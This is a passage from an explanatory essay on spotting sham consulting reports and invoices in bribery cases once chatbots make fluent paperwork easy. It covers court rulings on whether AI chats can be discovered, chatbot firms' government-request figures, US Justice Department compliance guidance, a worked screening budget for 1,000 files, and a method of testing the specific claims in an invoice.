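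The case is a weaker precedent for sham paperwork than it may seem. Heppner wrote the documents in 2025, after he knew he was a target, and they outlined his defence. They were not requests to fabricate a contract or report. Agents found them in his home, so the ruling doesn't show that investigators can get such records from a chatbot company. The court decided only that prosecutors could read the documents, not that a jury could see them.

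Other courts have disagreed with parts of it. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, a law firm's survey, counts at least eight rulings in about four months, all by trial courts and none yet reviewed on appeal. Several judges in civil cases protected chats that people, mostly those representing themselves, had used to prepare for litigation. One of them, in *Assini v. Hayward*, quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a defendant's ChatGPT records. Another judge ordered an expert witness to hand over her prompts because the other side is entitled to examine an expert's method.

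That disagreement probably matters little for sham consulting, because it concerns people who were preparing for a court case. A consultant who asks a chatbot for a gas-market study in the middle of a contract isn't seeking legal advice or preparing for litigation, so neither protection would normally cover the request. The dispute would matter for chats from after the investigation began, like Heppner's.

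A Delaware civil case, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), is closer in substance. The games company Krafton had bought a studio and could owe the sellers up to $250 million more under an earnout, a clause that raises the price if the business does well. On March 16, the Court of Chancery found that Krafton had breached the agreement by dismissing three executives without valid cause and taking control of the studio, according to *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026).

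Van Ness Feldman's *AI in the Courtroom and the Boardroom* reports that the Krafton opinion quoted at length from an AI-generated strategy document as direct evidence that the company had invented its reasons afterwards. Krafton's chief executive admitted deleting the relevant ChatGPT logs, but the other side still had access to the strategy document. A sham deliverable is also a justification invented for a decision already made, so similar evidence could be very damaging in a bribery case. It would be easiest to obtain where an employee wrote the paperwork on the company's own systems, as Raytheon's staff did without a chatbot.

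The company's position is much worse if the consultant used a private account. OpenAI (2026) accepts subpoenas in civil proceedings, but notifies the user before disclosing anything, where that is lawful and appropriate. The company would therefore need a lawsuit first, and the notice would alert the consultant to the investigation. For government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process unless there is a danger of death or serious injury.

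Authorities are using this route more often. OpenAI counts search warrants and similar legal process as "content requests", separately from demands for names, e-mail addresses and payment details. Its *Government requests for user data* reports list 13 content requests in the second half of 2024, of which 10 led to disclosure, and 75 in the second half of 2025, of which 62 did. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Anthropic received only two in the second half of 2025 and provided data for both.

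The totals are not broken down by crime, so they don't show whether any request concerned bribery or false invoices. They are still tiny for services with so many users. Non-content requests are more common, and OpenAI received 620 in the first half of 2026, but an account holder's name and payment details can't show what they asked the chatbot to write. An investigator would normally need some other reason to suspect the consultant before seeking the chats.

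## Whether investigators should change what they check

Most companies will never see a consultant's chatbot account or bank statements. They have limited staff hours to divide between reading the paperwork, checking their own payments and finding out whether anyone did the work. US prosecutors have published some of the questions they ask companies about these checks.

### What US prosecutors ask companies

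The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) helps prosecutors judge how seriously a company tried to prevent a crime. Their judgement can affect the form of any prosecution, the size of the fine and what the company has to do afterwards. The document describes consultants as a common means of concealing bribes and lists "questionable payments to third-party consultants" among its examples of high-risk areas.

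Prosecutors should ask whether the contract describes the services specifically, whether the consultant is actually doing the work, and whether the fee is in line with what such work pays in that industry and region. They can answer only the first question by reading the contract. They may also ask whether the company has a right to inspect the consultant's books and has ever used it.

These questions probably predate the concern about chatbots. *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, the speech announcing the September 2024 update, lists three main additions, none of which is about checking consultants' work. One addition concerns new technology, and Argentieri's example of a scheme that technology makes possible was "false approvals and documentation generated by AI". Prosecutors would ask whether a company exposed to such schemes had tools to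 confirm that its data were accurate or reliable, which an AI-text detector can't do.

The written guidance is more general. Prosecutors may ask how a company limits deliberate or reckless misuse of technology, including by its own insiders. The law firm Pillsbury takes this to cover both a company's own use of AI and its exposure to schemes that use AI-generated content. In a sham consulting case, the insider misusing the technology may be the manager who ordered the work.

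The guidance on keeping messages may help more in bribery cases than the questions about AI. Prosecutors consider whether a company can preserve business messages on personal phones and in apps that delete them automatically. If a company loses its managers' messages, it has little evidence except the consultant's file.

The department does not seem to have revised this guidance since. Legal 500's *What Prosecutors Look For In A Customs Compliance Program* (November 23, 2026) still treats it as the prosecutors' standard. In March 2026 the department adopted its first enforcement policy for all its divisions. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the policy did not change what a company must do after an offence, including finding the root cause and retaining business records.

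On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", its current term for AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations. Under the guidance, companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorised to do and how managers learn of incidents. The guidance addresses a different problem from a consultant's invented report, although it would presumably cover an AI system that a company allows to approve invoices.

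None of this is evidence that any particular check works. The department says its 2024 questions are not a checklist or a formula, and prosecutors normally ask them after something has gone wrong.

### Practitioners and their interests

Some practitioners go further and warn that convincing paperwork now proves little. Among them are Addington of the advisory firm Stout, the lawyer Arun Chauhan and the software company Emburse. All three could gain business from clients who agree. Their advice mostly concerns forged documents, so it is less useful against a sham consultant, who sends his own invoices.

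Officials also want companies to spend more on compliance. A. Tysen Duva, who heads the Justice Department's Criminal Division, neither sells compliance services nor pays for them. He told a conference in October 2026 that boards should approve ample resources for compliance, according to Appel (2026), in *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*.

The practitioners' warning is plausible, given what happened to job letters on Freelancer.com. But a company can't work out from the warning how many hours of checking to move, or what it would lose by moving them.

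### The case for moving effort

Moving effort away from the text makes sense only if textual warning signs have become rarer in sham files. They probably have, but some offenders are still careless. Takilant handed over pages from Wikipedia under a $30 million contract, and people who expect nobody to read a report may not bother to use a chatbot. Reviewers should still act on a pasted report if they come across one, so they only need to decide how much time to spend looking.

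Signs outside the text also have to stay useful for longer than signs in it. The main difficulty is that the company usually can't trace the money once it leaves the consultant's account. A right to inspect the consultant's books helps most before the company pays, when it can still withhold the fee. This gap is a good reason to add substance checks, but it does little to justify going back to judging the prose, which contains no information about the account.

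The two kinds of check may not compete for resources at the screening stage, but they do compete for analysts' time. Software can screen a thousand reports for the price of a restaurant meal, so a company could keep its text screen and add a payment screen. Finding out whether each flagged file is a sham costs much more. An analyst who spends a day on a vague but honest invoice has less time to call the people a consultant claims to have met.

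Finally, somebody independent has to act on what the checks find. A VimpelCom employee visited a supposed supplier's office, which was an excellent substance check, but the managers running the scheme could ignore it. Prosecutors may ask whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a transaction. If they never have, replacing one check with another is unlikely to help much.

Even a company that accepts the whole argument should keep collecting paperwork. A false entry in the books can itself be an offence under US law, and false papers help prove that people knew what they were doing. Legal 500 cites a customs complaint alleging that Global Office Furniture used one invoice to bill its customer and another, with a lower price, for the customs authority. The Justice Department characterises this as deliberate fraud. Two invoices with different prices are harder to explain as a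 mistake than a single wrong price.

Concealment can also count against a company when prosecutors decide whether to charge it. Under a directive of October 1, 2026, prosecutors in the Justice Department's National Fraud Enforcement Division are to give concealment "great weight", according to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive*. Foreign bribery is not one of the directive's four priority areas, so the directive is only indirectly relevant to sham consultants.

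### A budget for 1,000 files

The invented rates from the earlier worked example show what a company would lose by dropping the text screen. Suppose it has 1,000 consulting files, 20 of them sham. The text screen used to flag 60% of the sham files and now flags 15%. It still flags 10% of the genuine files. The payment screen flags 50% of the sham files and 2% of the genuine ones. If the two screens are independent, the results are as follows:

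| Screen | Sham files found | False alarms | Files followed up per sham found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone, before models | 12 | 98 | 9 |
| Text alone, now | 3 | 98 | 34 |
| Payment alone | 10 | About 20 | 3 |
| Extra from adding text to payment, before models | 6 | About 96 | 17 |
| Extra from adding text to payment, now | 1.5 | About 96 | 65 |

Before language models, the text screen alone found more shams than the payment screen, though it needed almost four times as many follow-ups. On these figures, the text screen used to be worthwhile. Adding it to a payment screen raised the number of shams found from 10 to 16, but now raises it only to 11.5.

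Whether following up on suspicious text is still worthwhile depends on the size of the contracts. If each follow-up costs $500, finding one more sham through its text used to cost about $8,500 and now costs about $32,500. Spending that much makes sense if the sham is a $2 million contract but is wasteful if it is a $20,000 fee.

Investigators might find more shams, though, by spending the same hours on other checks. After the payment screen, 10 shams remain among about 970 unflagged files. Checking 97 of those files at random would find one sham on average, and choosing them by textual signs now finds only half a case more. If shams were just twice as common among the largest tenth of the contracts as among the rest of the unflagged files, checking that tenth would find about 1.8. That is slightly more than the 1.5 found by the text screen, and choosing files by contract size doesn't require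 anyone to read them for style.

This conclusion depends heavily on the number of false alarms staying at 98. If honest consultants also use models and only 2.5% of their files look suspicious, adding the text screen still finds 1.5 extra shams but raises only about 24 false alarms. The company would then follow up 17 files for each extra sham, the same as before language models. The text screen would find few shams, but it would waste little time, so dropping it would make no sense. Nobody knows whether the real number of false alarms is closer to 98 or 24, so a company should count its own before deciding.

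The signs may not be independent either. If careless consultants also use suspicious accounts, the payment screen already catches many of the files that the text would flag, and the extra gain is below 1.5. If the share of sham files with payment signs fell to 20%, the payment screen would find 4 shams with about 20 false alarms. It would still require about six follow-ups per sham found, but it would miss 16 shams, so a company couldn't rely on it alone.

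US prosecutors may ask how a company measures the "accuracy, precision, or recall" of its data models. Precision is the share of flagged files that are sham, and recall is the share of sham files that the screen flags. The payment screen has a precision of 34% and a recall of 50%, compared with 3% and 15% for the weakened text screen. Accuracy, the share of all files classified correctly, is misleading here because 980 of the 1,000 files are genuine. A screen that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate, slightly higher than the payment screen's 97%.

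Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because it requires knowing about the shams that went undetected. Thoroughly investigating 100 randomly chosen files would turn up two shams on average, and about 13% of the time it would turn up none.

### Keep document checks, replace them or test the claims

A clean result from a document-quality check now means little. A company could still keep its checks as they are, since they are familiar and a clerk can apply them without calling anybody. But this would be risky, partly because the checks leave a record that the company looked at every file, which can give false assurance. The company would also still have to spend most of its follow-up time on files flagged for their wording.

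Replacing document checks with flow and substance checks would free that time, but it would let through even the crudest fakes if their payments looked normal. Companies that stopped reading reports altogether could also face legal risk. Legal 500 warns importers that relying blindly on a customs broker does not protect them, because the False Claims Act, a US civil fraud law, treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act treats deliberate ignorance similarly, so leaving a report unread would weaken a company's defence that it believed in the consultant.

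A better policy is to go on reading the documents but ignore how good they look. The reviewer treats each one as a list of claims about people, dates, work and money, and picks a few to test with somebody outside the scheme. Take this invented invoice line:

"Distributor interviews in Izmir, May 12–14, two senior consultants, 96 hours at $250: $24,000."

The line is specific, its arithmetic is correct and a document-quality check would pass it. It contains at least six claims:

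| Claim | Who could confirm it | Honest reason it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The interviews took place | The distributors | They spoke on condition of anonymity |
| Two consultants were in Izmir on those dates | The hotel or airline | They did some interviews by video |
| Both people are senior | The two people and their earlier clients | A junior colleague stood in |
| They worked 96 hours | The two people, with notes and dated drafts | The total includes writing up |
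| $250 an hour is a normal price | Other firms that do such interviews | The expertise is scarce |
| The company needed the interviews | Staff outside the ordering manager's team | The company later dropped the project |

An investigator can question the hours before calling anyone. The 96 hours, split between two people over three days, come to 16 hours each per day. They may have spent half the hours preparing and writing up, but then the consultant should be able to say so and show the notes. A reviewer looking for vague wording would probably not have done the division, because the line isn't vague.

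The reviewer doesn't need to test all six claims. Calling one distributor and asking one of the two consultants about the trip might take a couple of hours. The reviewer should choose the claims without telling the consultant or the manager, and ask for an explanation if one fails, since honest invoices contain mistakes too. If the claims hold up, the company has some reason to think the work happened. It still doesn't know where the fee went, so it has to run the payment screen as well.

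If an invoice reads only "advisory services, May", the reviewer can send it back and ask for names, dates and tasks before the company pays. An honest consultant can usually fill in what is missing. But asking for these details leaves the company worse off if the reviewer checks none of them, because a sham consultant can use a chatbot to invent them.

The main drawback of this policy is the time it takes. If testing a file takes three hours, 1,000 files take 3,000 hours, or nearly two working years for one person. Testing only the 30 or so files with payment flags and the largest tenth of the rest would take about 380 hours. On the invented figures, those files would contain nearly 12 of the 20 shams, about as many as the text screen used to flag. The tests would miss some of them, particularly where the consultant did real work and also paid a bribe.

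Asking for records burdens honest consultants who keep few of them or have promised their sources confidentiality. A company can reduce the burden by saying in the contract which records it may ask for and by accepting other evidence when one record is missing.

### What suits a compliance officer, an auditor and a prosecutor

Testing claims suits compliance officers best, because they can act while the company still has the money. They should run the payment screen on every consultant, test claims in the files it flags and in the largest contracts, and report the results to someone other than the manager who ordered the work. Free software for finding copied text is worth keeping as long as following up its flags leaves time for the other work. Compliance officers should never close a tip just because the consultant's file looks good.

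Tips also deserve some of investigators' time. In ACFE's surveys, they expose more fraud than any other method, and Legal 500 notes that most customs fraud cases under the False Claims Act begin with a whistleblower rather than a government audit. US prosecutors may ask whether a company tests its hotline by following a report from start to finish. A company could test its invoice checks the same way, by having someone outside accounts payable follow a few consulting invoices through the whole process and note which claims anyone verified.

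External auditors can't test the claims in every consulting file or compel a consultant's bank to hand over statements. For a few of the largest or most unusual fees, though, they can compare the payee's bank account with the contract and ask staff outside the ordering department what the consultant did. If doubts remain, auditors should take them to the board's audit committee. For routine fees, they will probably still have to rely on documents, but they should give a complete, well-written file less credit than they used to.

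Prosecutors have the most to lose if companies stop collecting paperwork. They can trace money through banks and compel testimony, so fluent prose is a smaller obstacle for them once a case has begun. But they still need the file for statements that somebody made and can't take back. If an invoice names two consultants, a city and three days, a prosecutor can contact the consultants and the hotel. If neither consultant did the work, the prosecutor can ask the manager who approved the invoice why he certified it.

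Prosecutors also influence what companies check, because companies want credit for their compliance programmes. The Justice Department already tells prosecutors to find out whether a company has a "paper program", one that exists mainly in documents. Language models make those documents easier to produce, including due diligence reports and activity summaries for every consultant. Prosecutors would therefore learn more by asking to see a payment that the company held up because a claim failed a check than by asking to see the files.
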